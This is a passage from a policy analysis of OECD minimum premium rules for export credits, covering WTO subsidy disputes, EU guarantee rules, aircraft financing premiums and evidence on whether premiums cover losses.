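A government can lose a case solely because its programme fails item (j), although meeting item (j) may not be a sufficient defence. In the leading example, Brazil challenged three US guarantee programmes for farm exports, which the Arrangement does not cover, as part of a wider complaint about cotton. Davey and Sapir (2010) report that the original panel found in 2004 that the premiums did not cover the programmes' long-term costs, which made the guarantees prohibited export subsidies.

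The United States then revised one of the programmes, GSM 102, and Brazil challenged the new version. The evidence was harder to interpret this time because the final losses on recent guarantees were still unknown. Updated American budget estimates showed the programme covering its costs, but the second panel dismissed them. It noted instead that the fees did not rise enough with risk and were below the OECD's minimum premium rates.

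The Office of the US Trade Representative objected to all of this in its *U.S. Opening Statement* at the April 2008 appeal hearing. It argued that item (j) does not require fees to be scaled to risk, and that the panel should not have relied on the comparison with the OECD rates.

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, agreed in June 2008 that the panel had been wrong to dismiss the American estimates. It still upheld the result, because some financial estimates showed a loss and others did not, and the programme's design made a loss more likely than not. The two countries settled the whole cotton dispute in 2014, when the United States agreed to pay $300 million to a Brazilian cotton fund and to tighten the terms of GSM 102.

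The minimum premium thus served as evidence in a binding trade dispute, although it was non-binding and did not apply to the exports in question. The evidence was imperfect, because a fee below a negotiated minimum does not prove that a programme loses money.

Agencies can also cite the minimum in their defence. The OECD records that the Participants designed the 2010 rules on buyer risk partly to protect agencies from WTO challenges to whole programmes. An agency that always charges the minimum can argue that it prices by risk and expects to break even. After the Korean ruling, however, that argument is not a defence against a complaint that one borrower paid less than the market price.

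### Item (k) shelters loans but not guarantees

The exception in item (k) can protect an export credit even if it is a subsidy. In 2000 a WTO panel set out the limits of the exception in a dispute over Canadian aircraft finance. To qualify, a deal must meet four conditions:

1. The state lends, refinances a loan or supports its interest rate, at a fixed rate and for at least two years.
2. The interest rate is no lower than the Arrangement's minimum.
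3. The deal respects the other rules that limit how generous the terms can be, including the minimum premium.
4. The deal does not depart from those rules, even to match a competitor. Exceptions that the Arrangement itself permits are allowed.

Canada argued that guarantees should also qualify for the exception, because the guaranteed loan carries interest. The panel replied that the Arrangement's minimum interest rates do not apply to guarantees and insurance (pure cover), which therefore can neither comply with nor violate them. Most official support is pure cover, so the exception does not protect most of the market.

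The premium rules have legal force for direct loans, because a state that lends at the minimum interest rate but charges too little premium loses the protection of item (k) for that loan. If a state lends $100 million at the minimum fixed rate to the category 5 government in the worked example, it can rely on item (k) as long as it charges the 9.53% minimum premium. A state that guarantees a bank's loan instead cannot rely on item (k), even if it charges the 9.69% minimum.

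The panel read the exception narrowly because the Participants can rewrite the Arrangement at any time. A broad reading would have let a small group of mostly rich countries exempt themselves from a treaty that binds everyone else. In 2000 the Participants did not publish their minimum premiums, so the panel said that outsiders should be presumed to comply with the premium rules until the Participants made the figures public, which they have since done.

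The position of an agency that matches a low offer is less certain. The panel applied a version of the Arrangement that treated matching a non-compliant offer as itself non-compliant. The present text treats such matching as compliant, but that may not satisfy a future panel. The Canadian panel also objected that outsiders could not see the terms Participants were matching and so could not offer the same.

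In the earlier tender, an agency matched an outsider's 4% premium on a guarantee. Item (k) does not protect guarantees, so the agency could comply with the Arrangement and still grant a prohibited subsidy. The outsider's offer could be challenged on the same ground if someone could prove its terms.

### How the EU makes the rules binding

Regulation 1233/2011 makes the Arrangement law throughout the European Union. The Arrangement's text is attached as an annex, which the European Commission amends when the Participants agree on changes. Member states must report to the Commission every year on their export credit programmes. If a national agency persistently charged less than the minimum premium, the Commission could take its government to the EU Court of Justice. EU membership also extends the Arrangement to Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, none of which had joined the OECD by February 2026.

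Most state guarantees in the EU are for domestic borrowers. A 2008 Commission notice explains when such a guarantee contains no state aid, the EU's term for a subsidy that may distort competition. The borrower must not be in financial difficulty and must pay a market price for the guarantee. The guarantee must be for a particular transaction, with a fixed maximum amount and a time limit, and should normally cover no more than 80% of the loan. If there is no market price for a comparable guarantee, the Commission compares the total cost of the guaranteed loan with that of a similar loan without a guarantee, much as under the WTO's benefit test.

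For small and medium-sized firms, the notice offers a simpler option, a list of annual premiums that the Commission accepts as free of aid:

| Credit rating | Premium per year, on the guaranteed amount |
|---|---|
| **AAA to AA-** | 0.4% |
| **A+ to A-** | 0.55% |
| **BBB+ to BBB-** | 0.8% |
| **BB+ to BB-** | 2.0% |
| **B+ and B** | 3.8% |
| **B-** | 6.3% |
| **CCC or worse** | No accepted premium |

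Schemes that guarantee many loans have to charge enough to cover expected losses, running costs and a return on capital. The notice assumes capital of 8% of the guaranteed amount for most borrowers and a return of at least 4% on that capital, which adds 0.32% a year. For the $100 million loan in the example, this would raise the required premium from 0.8% to 1.12%, so the 1% premium that passed the cost test would be too low.

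The notice does not apply to export credit guarantees, but it shows what a price floor can achieve with a central enforcer. Governments must notify the Commission before they grant aid, and the Commission can forbid the aid or order them to recover it from the company with interest. A member state cannot avoid this by taking a more optimistic view of the risk.

The Commission has acted against an unwritten guarantee, which makes its powers relevant to implied AI backstops. It decided that France had given the postal operator La Poste an implied, unlimited guarantee, because La Poste's public status protected it from ordinary insolvency proceedings. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2014.

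### The limits of WTO law

The WTO's subsidy agreement covers only goods. Participants must also charge the minimum premium on loans for engineering services, but there is no comparable WTO rule to invoke against a non-participant that undercharges for such a loan. The WTO's services agreement commits members to negotiate about subsidies and has no equivalent of items (j) and (k). This gap would matter for AI developers, which mostly sell services.

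Subsidies that do not depend on exporting are harder to challenge. Under the Trade Compliance Center text, the complaining country must show that the subsidy is specific to certain firms or industries and that it harmed another member's interests, for instance by significantly holding down prices. The agreement at first presumed serious harm when a subsidy exceeded 5% of a product's value, but WTO members let that provisional presumption lapse after five years.

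The cotton dispute illustrates the proof required. Besides the export guarantees, Brazil challenged two kinds of payment to American cotton growers, which together exceeded $2 billion a year and provided 35% of the growers' revenue in the 2004 marketing year. The United States had about 40% of world cotton exports. Both governments ran Brazil's economic model to estimate how much higher world prices would have been without the payments. They got 8.2% to 8.9% with Brazil's assumptions and 1.4% to 2.3% with American ones.

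The WTO Appellate Body considered that the evidence as a whole supported a finding of significant harm, though it thought the panel could have explained this more clearly. A country complaining about a domestic guarantee for a foreign technology company would find such harm harder to prove, because it would have no single world price to model.

A government that wins a WTO dispute gets no compensation for orders its exporters have already lost. Pahis points out in *Appeals after the Appellate Body* that WTO remedies apply only to the future, and only after all appeals are over. Around the start of 2000, one panel ruled that a government might have to recover a past subsidy. But in the Canadian case that followed, neither Canada nor Brazil wanted the panel to adopt that approach. Governments that subsidise their own exporters have reason to prefer weak remedies, even when they bring the complaint.

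Since December 2019 a government that loses before a panel has also been able to block the ruling by appealing "into the void", in Pahis's phrase. The ruling never takes effect because the Appellate Body has too few members to hear the appeal. The United States refused to approve new members, and it accuses the body of departing from the agreed rules. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) sets out that case.

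In April 2020, nineteen WTO members, including the EU and China, agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. The United States did not join. A European complaint about Chinese guarantees could therefore still end in a binding ruling, but the United States could block a binding ruling on American guarantees by appealing.

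## Aircraft: a premium floor among a few producing states

A separate agreement, the Aircraft Sector Understanding, sets minimum premiums for civil aircraft. Few states make airliners, and each backs one or two large manufacturers. The United States backs Boeing, several European governments back Airbus, and Brazil backs Embraer. Canada backed Bombardier until the company left the airliner business in 2020. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists eleven members, the same as for the main Arrangement except that Brazil belongs only to the aircraft agreement and Türkiye only to the main one.

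### Brazil and Canada at the WTO

In the 1990s Embraer and Bombardier were the main rivals in regional jets. Brazil's PROEX programme paid part of the interest on foreign airlines' loans to buy Embraer planes, up to 3.8 percentage points a year, or $760,000 in the first year of a $20 million loan. Canada lent to Bombardier's customers through its export credit agency and the Canada Account, a fund for deals the agency would not take on at its own risk. Brazil and Canada each filed a WTO complaint against the other.

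In 1999 the Appellate Body found that Brazil's PROEX payments on aircraft, Canada Account loans and some Canadian funding for aircraft development were prohibited export subsidies. Both governments changed their programmes, but in 2000 the WTO found that neither had fully complied.

Brazil then rewrote PROEX so that its payments would not push a borrower's interest rate below the OECD minimum, and in 2001 a panel accepted that the new version could be lawful. That year Canada offered the American airline Air Wisconsin a loan on terms that it said matched a Brazilian offer, and Bombardier won the order. Brazil complained, and in 2002 a panel ruled that matching was no defence. It also ruled against some Canadian loans to Comair, another American airline, and to Air Nostrum of Spain.

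The WTO allowed both governments to retaliate:

| Government | Subsidy it could retaliate against | Limit on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada** (2000) | PROEX payments | C$344.2 million a year |
| **Brazil** (2003) | Canadian loans to the three airlines | US$247.8 million in total |

The arbitrators based the amount of permitted retaliation on the size of the subsidy rather than on the orders the other side had lost. They valued the subsidy in the Canadian loans at $206.5 million and added 20% because Canada had said it would keep its commitment to Air Wisconsin. Neither government used its right to retaliate.

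### How far litigation explains the agreement

The first aircraft rules date from 1986. In July 2007 the Participants and Brazil replaced them with a new agreement, which the OECD says provided a framework for exchanging information and settling disputes early. The OECD also says the 2011 revision was designed partly to "avoid litigations in other forums", which suggests that some of these governments had already faced each other in court.

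The lawsuits also changed what each side could gain by staying outside an agreement. Canada had learned that it could win an order by matching a rival's financing terms and then lose the case. Brazil had already tied PROEX to the OECD's minimum interest rate, because WTO law protects loans that follow the OECD's interest rate rules. Brazil therefore had less to give up by joining than it would have had in 1996, and it gained a say in rules it already had to track.

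But the market changed in the four years between the last WTO award and the agreement. Embraer began to deliver larger jets, and Bombardier was planning one that would compete with the smallest Boeing and Airbus models. The United States and the EU therefore had their own reasons to want Brazil in the agreement. They had also agreed on aircraft rules in 1986, before the WTO existed, so a few producing states can reach a deal without a lawsuit.

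China and Russia offer only a weak comparison with Brazil. The OECD invited both to join in February 2011 and cited Brazil as the model, according to Scoop's *China and Russia invited to new aircraft financing agreement*, a repost of the organisation's press release. Neither was a member in January 2026, although China's C919 airliner had been carrying passengers since 2023. Neither had fought a WTO dispute over aircraft loans, which fits the view that litigation led Brazil to join. But both also sold few airliners abroad, so they had less to gain from joining.

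Litigation probably does more to explain why Brazil joined than why the aircraft rules exist. Goodwill explains little, given that Brazil brought another WTO case in 2017, this time over Canadian aid for developing Bombardier's new jet, and dropped it only in 2021, after Bombardier had sold the programme. The two governments had stopped fighting over loans to airlines, but the agreement did not cover aid for designing aircraft.

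The members also eased the 2011 premium increase by letting quotas of aircraft already under contract keep older terms. Mondaq's *The 2011 Aircraft Sector Understanding on Export Credits* lists quotas of 69 large and 92 regional aircraft for the 2007 terms. Some planes could keep pre-2007 terms, with a minimum premium of 3%, while the new scale started at 4.98% for the most creditworthy airlines.

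### Rating the airline together

The 2007 agreement set different terms for different aircraft models. Since 2011 the same terms have applied to all models, according to the *Summary of 2011 Sector Understanding on Export Credits for Civil Aircraft* (2011) by the Aviation Working Group (AWG), which represents manufacturers, leasing companies and banks. The premium now depends mainly on the airline's credit rating, which puts the airline in one of eight classes, from 1 (AAA to BBB-) to 8 (CC to C).

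Under the main Arrangement, each agency rates the borrower itself and rivals may copy the mildest rating. The aircraft members instead keep a shared, confidential list of airlines, and every agency must use the class on it. If an agency wants to add or move an airline, the procedure in the OECD text is:

1. The secretariat passes the proposal on within two working days, without naming the proposer.
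2. The other members have ten working days to object. Silence counts as consent.
3. If someone objects, experts have ten more working days to agree, and then the members themselves have five.
4. If they still disagree, a member can have a credit rating agency decide. The airline normally pays for this.

An airline's old risk class stays in force during a dispute over its rating, so an agency cannot win an order by giving the airline a better rating before the dispute is settled. A class expires after twelve months at most, although an agency already committed to a deal can keep using it for longer. The system suits a market with a limited number of airlines. Classifying every company that buys machinery on credit would be far more work.

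Matching is also narrower under the aircraft text, which provides for it only against offers from non-members, after ten days' notice and "taking into account" the matching state's international obligations. Since the Air Wisconsin ruling, that phrase can be read as a warning that matching may breach those obligations.

### The two parts of the premium

The minimum premium is a risk-based rate plus a surcharge that follows the market. The risk-based rate changes once a year, on 15 April, and depends on how much lenders lose when secured loans default. The members take a four-year average of Moody's figures for bank loans with a first claim on collateral, and convert it into one of four levels. For class 5, which holds airlines rated B, the levels give these rates:

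| Average loss in a default | Loss used in the formula | Risk-based rate for class 5, per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 30%** | 19% | 151 basis points |
| **30% to below 35%** | 21% | 167 basis points |
| **35% to below 45%** | 23% | 183 basis points |
| **45% or more** | 25% | 199 basis points |

The steps are coarse. A rise in the average from 34.9% to 35% would increase the risk-based rate for every airline by almost 10%, but a rise from 35% to 44% would not change it.

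The surcharge changes every January, April, July and October. Since April 2026 the formula has been:

Surcharge = blend factor × [50% × (median spread − 29) − risk-based rate]

The median spread is a 90-day average of what investors charge companies with the same credit rating, in basis points above a reference rate. The formula halves it because a lender that can seize the aircraft loses less in a default. The blend factor falls from 70% in class 1 to 35% in classes 6 to 8. A negative result counts as zero, so the premium never drops below the risk-based rate. The premium also cannot exceed twice that rate or rise by more than 10% in a quarter.

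The blend factors make premiums for the weakest airlines follow the market least closely. Suppose the halved spread for class 5 is 250 basis points and the risk-based rate is 183. The gap is 67 basis points but the surcharge is only 27, so the state may charge 210, which is 40 below the formula's estimate of the market price. With a factor of 70%, the surcharge would have been about 47.

The spread is also an imperfect guide to the price of loans secured on aircraft, because it covers companies in general and the two can move differently. TXF's *ASU rate rise surprise* (2018) reported that a rise in the minimum rates that July puzzled some people, because banks' margins on secured aircraft loans seemed to be falling.

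### Pricing a loan to a B-rated airline

Suppose a class 5 airline borrows $100 million for twelve years, secured on the aircraft. The OECD's *Export credits* page records new minimum rates from 15 July 2026, and the next quarterly update was due on 15 October. An agency pricing this loan in late 2026 must use the October table. The following calculation uses published rates from 2024 to show the steps:

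1. **Risk-based rate.** The base rate of 151 basis points, multiplied by 23/19, gives 183.
2. **Surcharge.** The minimum in the OECD's *2011 ASU* (2024) table for April was 187, so the surcharge was about 4. That implies a median spread of roughly 415, since 40% × [50% × (415 − 29) − 183] = 4. By July the surcharge for this class had gone, and the minimum was 183.
3. **Conversion.** The OECD's *2011 ASU* (2024) table for July converts 183 basis points a year into 10.38% up front, or $10.38 million.
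4. **Cape Town discount.** If the airline's country qualifies for the full 10%, the minimum falls to 9.34%, or $9.34 million.

The formula keeps the class 5 minimum, before discounts and special surcharges, between 151 and 397 basis points a year, however spreads moved between 2024 and late 2026. The lower limit assumes the smallest loss level and no surcharge, and the upper limit is twice the highest risk-based rate.

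The airline must also provide two extra protections because it is in class 5. At least one must come from a stronger group: a loan that covers five percentage points less of the aircraft's price, equal instalments of principal, or repayment within ten years. The other can be a security deposit, lease payments made in advance or a maintenance reserve. The agency may waive one protection from the stronger group if it raises the premium by 15%. The premium also rises by 15% if instalments are half-yearly instead of quarterly, and by 35% if the repayment term is extended to as long as 15 years.

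These percentages multiply. If the airline in the July example pays half-yearly and leaves out one of the stronger protections, its minimum is 10.38% × 1.15 × 1.15 × 0.9 = 12.35%. Adding the two surcharges and subtracting the discount would give 12.46%, overstating the premium by about $100,000.

The minimum rises slowly in a panic. Starting from 183, it would need eight quarterly increases of up to 10% to reach its cap of 366, even if the median spread jumped immediately to the roughly 1,310 basis points that would justify the cap. Airlines could therefore get state cover well below the market price for up to two years. *Export credit*, by the industry group AWG, calls for rules that do not displace private lenders but leave more export credit available when markets are disrupted. A slow rise helps keep export credit available but makes it more likely to displace private lenders.

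### A discount for better repossession law

A mortgage on an aircraft is worth little if a court in the airline's country takes three years to release the plane to the lender. Under the Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol, lenders record their claims in an international registry, and countries can commit to letting a lender take the aircraft back within a fixed time if the airline becomes insolvent.

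To qualify for the discount, a country must ratify the treaty, make certain declarations under it, and put them into its national law. A government that proposes adding a country to the qualifying list must supply an analysis of that law and a questionnaire answered by a qualified law firm. The OECD's *Cape Town List* (2018) accepted Angola but marked Afghanistan's implementation as not confirmed, although Afghanistan had made the declarations.

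The members normally decide by consensus, but if they cannot agree about the list, their chairman makes a recommendation that reflects the majority view, and they must accept it. They can also remove a country from the list if it stops honouring its commitments, but loans already paid out keep their old premium.

In the example, the discount saves the airline $1.04 million. Unlike a more lenient credit rating, it gives the airline's government a reason to reduce the lender's risk. The members did not publish a calculation showing that the 10% discount matches the fall in expected losses, so it may be too large or too small.

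### The reference rate problem fixed in 2026

Moody's used to measure its median spreads against LIBOR, the rate at which large banks said they could borrow from each other. As LIBOR was phased out, Moody's moved to SOFR, a rate on overnight loans secured by US government debt. SOFR is usually lower because it includes almost no bank credit risk. If a company pays 8% and the reference rate falls from 4.29% to 4%, its measured spread rises from 371 to 400 basis points, even though the company is no riskier.

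Moody's data had been on the new basis since August 2022, according to the European Commission. The members discussed the problem that November and agreed a year later to temporarily subtract 29 basis points, the average difference. The OECD's *New ASU Text Relating to the Median Credit Spreads (MCS) Provision* (2026) made the correction permanent from 1 April 2026.

The correction changes the premium by much less than 29 basis points, because the formula halves the spread and then applies the blend factor. With a median spread of 450, the class 5 minimum is 194 basis points with the correction and 200 without it, which saves roughly $330,000 up front on a $100 million loan. The saving is about 10 basis points in class 1 and 5 in the riskiest classes. The correction makes no difference when the surcharge is zero with or without it.

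The Commission gives the correction as −29, but the formula already subtracts the correction, so entering −29 increases the spread instead of reducing it.

No member had an obvious interest in keeping the error, yet correcting it permanently took more than three years. Even when the premium is linked to the market, governments have to agree on how to correct it when the data change.

### The home markets of Airbus and Boeing

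The governments of the countries that make Airbus and Boeing aircraft also followed an informal practice that is not in the aircraft agreement. The American agency did not finance Boeing sales to airlines in France, Germany, Spain or the United Kingdom, and the European agencies did not finance Airbus sales to airlines in those countries or the United States. This kept state credit out of markets where large airlines could usually borrow privately, and spared each side from subsidising airlines in its rival's home countries.

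Canada and Brazil did not follow it. The WTO panel ruled against Canadian loans to Air Wisconsin, Comair and Air Nostrum, all of which were based in Airbus or Boeing home countries.

The agreement put airlines in those countries at a disadvantage. Delta objected that foreign competitors such as Air India and Emirates could buy Boeing jets with American guarantees that Delta could not get. Large European carriers had the same complaint about their Gulf rivals. In 2011 the US airlines' trade association sued the US export credit agency over guarantees for Air India. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the agency to explain its reasoning better but left the guarantees in place.

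The complaint was valid whenever the state charged less than the market. In the earlier example of a 40-basis-point gap, a foreign airline would save about $400,000 in the first year on a $100 million loan, while a home airline with the same credit rating would pay the full market price. Higher minimum premiums narrow that advantage. Extending state credit to home airlines would also have put them on equal terms, but it would have brought subsidised loans into the markets that needed them least.

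## Judging whether the minimum rates work

Governments adopted minimum premiums to cover losses, to make rival agencies charge similar prices, and to stop exporters from winning orders through cheap state guarantees. The evidence is fairly good on losses but thin on prices, and the figures on how governments compete today can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Do premiums cover losses?

In June 2026 Business at OECD argued that premiums more than cover losses, so some could fall. Using OECD data since 2009, it put premiums at SDR 87.9 billion, claims at 44.9 billion and operating charges at 13.5 billion. Agencies also recovered an amount equal to 77% of the claims. The group concluded that agencies would have stayed "profitable" with premiums 30% lower, even without counting recoveries. It asked for a 15% cut, limited to green and social projects.

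The OECD collects these figures every year, partly to check whether agencies meet their obligation to charge enough over the long term. The series from the OECD (2024) runs from 1999 to 2022. Its yearly totals add up as follows, in billions of SDR:

| Period | Premiums and fees | Claims | Operating costs | Balance before recoveries | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1999–2002** | 11.5 | 15.6 | 1.6 | −5.8 | 17.7 |
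| **2003–2008** | 18.1 | 12.1 | 3.2 | +2.8 | 54.7 |
| **2009–2022** | 67.9 | 37.9 | 11.3 | +18.8 | 30.1 |
| **Whole series** | 97.5 | 65.6 | 16.1 | +15.8 | 102.5 |

The early deficit doesn't show whether the minimum rates work, because they took effect only in April 1999 and most of the claims in those years presumably came from older loans. From 2005 onwards, premiums exceeded claims and costs in every year.

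Business at OECD's premium figure is hard to reconcile with this series. For total premiums to reach 87.9 billion by the end of 2024, agencies would have had to collect about 20 billion in two years, after collecting 4.8 billion in 2022. The group's figures for claims and costs don't require a similar jump. A premium total of 77.9 billion would fit the trend, but a 30% cut in premiums would then have left them 3.9 billion short of claims and costs.

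Premiums have therefore covered losses, but left less room for cuts than the group suggests. On the OECD's figures to 2022, agencies could have charged 28% less since 2009, or 16% less over the whole series, and still broken even without counting recoveries.

Leaving out recoveries is cautious, because agencies usually get some of their money back. But they cannot rely on recoveries arriving steadily. A third of the total since 1999 came in 2005 and 2006, when Russia and Nigeria, among others, paid off old government debts early.

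### What a surplus can hide

Norway's agency, then called GIEK, shows how misleading a long run of good years can be:

| Period | Premiums and fees | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| **1999–2014** | SDR 949 million | SDR 172 million |
| **2015–2021** | SDR 852 million | SDR 2,369 million |

Over the 23 years, the agency's claims exceeded its premiums by about 40%, but anyone judging it in 2014 would have concluded that it charged several times too much. The oil price collapsed that year, and the agency had covered many ships and rigs for offshore oil, so a single shock hit a large part of its business. It recovered only SDR 368 million from 2015 to 2021.

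Pooling results across many countries smooths out such shocks, but it does not protect against one that hits most borrowers at once. The period since 2009 is a reasonable test because it includes the aftermath of the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, though it does not include a wave of government defaults like that of the 1980s.

Governments would learn even less about the right price for an AI backstop from a record without losses. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance each year, 14 years without one would be 87% likely. If the annual chance were 3%, 14 years without one would still be 65% likely. A government that charged a third of the right price would probably have the same record of surpluses as one that charged enough.

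Timing can also create a surplus. Suppose an agency collects $5 million on each loan at the start and pays an average of $5 million in claims and costs six years later, so it breaks even. If it covers 5% more loans every year, this year's premiums will exceed this year's payments by 34%. Actual premium income grew by only about 2% a year from 2009 to 2022, which would produce a gap of 14% on the same assumptions. The actual gap was 38%, so growth explains only part of it.

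The totals also include short-term credits, which have no minimum premium, but these hardly affect the result. Among the agencies that report them separately, short-term credits produced a net cash flow of SDR 1.1 billion over 24 years, compared with 80.4 billion from longer credits. Direct lending has a larger effect. Canada's agency, a large lender, accounts for almost a quarter of premium and fee income since 2009. Without it, the surplus before recoveries falls from 18.8 billion to 13.9 billion.

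An agency can also run a surplus while underpricing particular loans, as in the earlier example of the politically connected exporter. Because agencies may charge more than the minimum, a surplus shows that the premiums they charged were high enough, but not that the minimum would have been.

### Are the rates now too high?

Some surplus is appropriate as a return to taxpayers for the risk they bear. The agencies' combined surplus has averaged about SDR 1.3 billion a year since 2009. The OECD series does not include the size of the underlying portfolios, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the return was excessive.

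The margin by which premiums exceeded claims and costs also shrank, from SDR 2.2 billion in 2019 to less than SDR 0.5 billion in 2022, the smallest since 2005. The Berne Union, an association of export credit and investment insurers, has more recent figures. Its *Export Credit & Investment insurance* reports that members paid $11.1 billion in claims in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The members include private insurers, and most of their business is short-term, so the rise is only a loose guide to claims on the loans that the minimum rates cover.

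The 15% discount that Business at OECD wants would lower the minimum for the category 5 government in the example deal from 8.73% to 7.42%. Agencies as a group could probably afford it in an average year. If green and social projects had brought in 40% of premiums, for instance, the discount would have cost about SDR 290 million in 2022, out of a surplus of SDR 461 million.

But an overall surplus is a weak argument for a discount on one kind of project. The group would need to show that wind farms and hospitals default less often than other borrowers with the same rating, and it offers no such evidence. If a company is safer because of what it builds, its agency can already put it in a better buyer category. The discount also wouldn't help one Participant's exporters against another's, since all of them could offer it. It might win some orders away from exporters in non-Participant countries,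 but the rest of the money would go to foreign buyers.

### Did prices converge?

For loans to governments, the minimum soon became the usual price. In Ex-Im Bank's 2003 comparison, only one G7 agency charged much more than the minimum. This suggests the floor was holding prices up. If every agency had wanted to charge more anyway, their prices would probably have been scattered above it.

Prices for companies, whose own risk then had no minimum, were scattered in just this way. The table shows each agency's average surcharge over the government rate in two countries:

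| Agency | Mexico | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex-Im Bank** | 5% | 1% |
| **Agency 1** | 121% | 119% |
| **Agency 2** | 15% | 3% |
| **Agency 3** | 22% | 10% |
| **Agency 4** | 21% | 10% |
| **Agency 5** | 9% | 39% |
| **Agency 6** | 51% | 53% |

If the minimum premium for a loan to the Mexican government had been $5 million, a Mexican company would have paid $5.25 million at Ex-Im Bank's average surcharge and $11.05 million at Agency 1's. Agency 1 was by far the most expensive in both countries, which suggests that its high prices were due more to its pricing method than to its customers.

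The same agencies in the same year thus charged similar prices where a minimum applied and very different prices where none did. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after one because nothing else about the agencies differed. But the agencies could price governments alike more easily than companies, because they already shared a country classification. Ex-Im Bank concluded that the 1997 package had reduced competition in risk pricing, but its review contains no prices from before 1999 to compare with those of 2003.

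In 2011 the Participants extended the minimum to the risk of individual companies. The evidence since then is indirect. The British agency charges the minimum on the vast majority of its longer deals, and prices would converge only if other agencies did the same. More indirect evidence comes from EXIM, the American agency, which surveyed 112 exporters, lenders and other users about the year 2025. Of the 58 who replied, 62% considered it less competitive than foreign agencies. They objected to the required American content, paperwork, the use of American ships, uncertainty about which deals qualify, and EXIM's caution about risk. EXIM's summary of the survey does not mention premiums.

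If premiums still differed widely between agencies, some of these customers should have complained about them. But the survey covers only recent users, so it may miss exporters who left because of the price. Agencies could also be charging similar premiums that are all too low, since the rules let one agency adopt a competitor's milder rating of the same company.

### Adjusting the rates from experience

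Article 28 of the OECD text keeps the original package's plan to raise or lower the minimum rates based on the agencies' own results and private lenders' prices. It calls the methods for doing this "premium feedback tools".

Agencies can learn only slowly from their own losses whether a premium is high enough. Suppose they cover 200 loans in one country category, each with a 10% chance of default and a 50% loss on default. A 5% premium would cover the expected losses, before running costs. They should expect 20 defaults, but chance alone could easily produce between about 12 and 28, which would imply a premium between 3% and 7%. The true range is wider because defaults tend to cluster, as when a recession or a fall in commodity prices hurts many borrowers at once. Even after several years, the agencies may not be able to tell that a premium is 40% too low.

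Comparing the minimum rates with private prices is quicker than comparing them with past losses, but private prices are scarcest in the riskiest countries, where lenders seldom offer long loans without state cover. Private prices are also usually higher than expected losses, so past losses might support a cut in the minimum rates while bond market prices support an increase. Article 28 does not specify which should prevail, so the Participants would have to negotiate.

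The minimum rates for country categories 1 to 7 have barely changed since 2011, apart from the 2023 reduction for long loans.

The Participants were due to complete a full review of the premium rules by 31 December 2024. The OECD's history of the Arrangement, dated February 2026, lists no premium milestone after July 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Report on developments in the EU’s export finance system* (2026) describes changes to the interest rate and aircraft rules in 2025 but no premium review. Neither document shows whether the Participants missed the deadline or held the review and left the rates unchanged.

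Leaving the minimum rates unchanged has an advantage, because every revision gives governments an opportunity to bargain for lower ones. The drawback is that an error in the original bargain can last for decades.

### Did governments start competing elsewhere?

A price floor can succeed on its own terms while governments move their subsidies to products it does not cover. EXIM tracks official support with a term of two years or more from the main agencies, in billions of dollars:

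| Type of support | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export credits under the Arrangement** | 66.9 | 55.8 | 98.5 |
| **Other export credits** | 49.0 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
| **Investment support** | 92.2 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| **Untied support** | 19.5 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| **Market windows** | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | 227.9 | 154.2 | 197.2 |

Export credit agencies offer three kinds of support that don't have to follow the Arrangement. Investment support finances a domestic company's subsidiaries or partners abroad. Untied support requires no minimum share of goods from the agency's own country. Under a market window, an agency makes or guarantees loans on commercial terms.

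The Arrangement's share of the total rose from 29% in 2016 to 50% in 2025, when its volume was the highest in the ten-year series. This appears to contradict the idea that business is moving outside the rules, but there are several reasons not to read it as a success for the minimum premium.

Most of the growth in volume was inflation. Volume rose 47% in dollars, but American consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 10%. The total was also below the roughly $120 billion reached in 2012, when agencies were making up for weak private lending after the financial crisis.

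Two countries account for the latest rise. From 2024 to 2025, Italy's credits grew from $16.9 billion to $26.4 billion, mainly because of large cruise ships, and France's grew from $12.1 billion to $19.8 billion, mainly because of a nuclear project. All other credits under the Arrangement combined fell by about $3.4 billion.

The cruise ship credits may not have had a minimum premium. According to the OECD's history, the 2002 ship agreement left minimum premiums for further work, and the ship rules have been separate from the main text since July 2023. If the Participants never completed that work, the price floor did not cover a large part of the growth in "Arrangement" credits.

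Agencies also offer "semi-tied" products, a group that EXIM describes as growing. These are technically untied, but the agency expects the borrower to benefit the agency's home economy, for instance by buying there. An agency can offer them on Arrangement terms or on market terms. One version is the shopping line, a single credit that a borrower can use for many purchases. Austria introduced it, and Germany, France and Belgium now have their own.

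Italy's export credit agency used to offer untied loans in the hope that borrowers would buy Italian goods. It now applies firmer criteria and has paused cover for borrowers and sectors that did not generate Italian exports. A loan made under these criteria serves much the same purpose as an export credit, but no minimum premium applies if it remains technically untied. Untied support was lower in 2025 than in 2016, but what remains may compete more directly with export credits.

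### Support for companies at home

The table leaves out support that agencies give to companies in their own countries. This support rose 67%, from $20.7 billion in 2024 to $34.6 billion in 2025, though the increase is smaller when measured from 2022, when the total was $24.2 billion. Italy provided $14.9 billion of the 2025 total, and the United Kingdom $6.8 billion.

These programmes finance factories and supply chains instead of foreign buyers' purchases. The British one, for example, guarantees part of a bank's loan to a company building its capacity to export. The American one, Make More in America, finances manufacturers that sell abroad.

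A state could use such a programme to get around the minimum premium. If it undercharges a turbine maker for a loan guarantee, saving the company $2 million, the company can take $2 million off the price of its turbines. The foreign buyer still pays the full minimum premium on its own loan. EXIM says these programmes have grown because governments want to secure supply chains and rebuild industry at home, and they would have those aims without any minimum premium. So although this growth is evidence that competition is broadening, it is weak evidence that the premium rules are the cause.

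### How much does China lend?

China's two agencies, China Eximbank and Sinosure, account for nearly all the export credits outside the Arrangement. EXIM estimates that they provided $23.5 billion in 2025, second only to Italy. Without data from either agency, EXIM built a database from news reports, commercial intelligence and academic research. EXIM adds Sinosure's cover to China Eximbank's ordinary loans, excluding those generous enough to count as aid, and subtracts an estimate of the overlap, because Sinosure can insure China Eximbank's loans.

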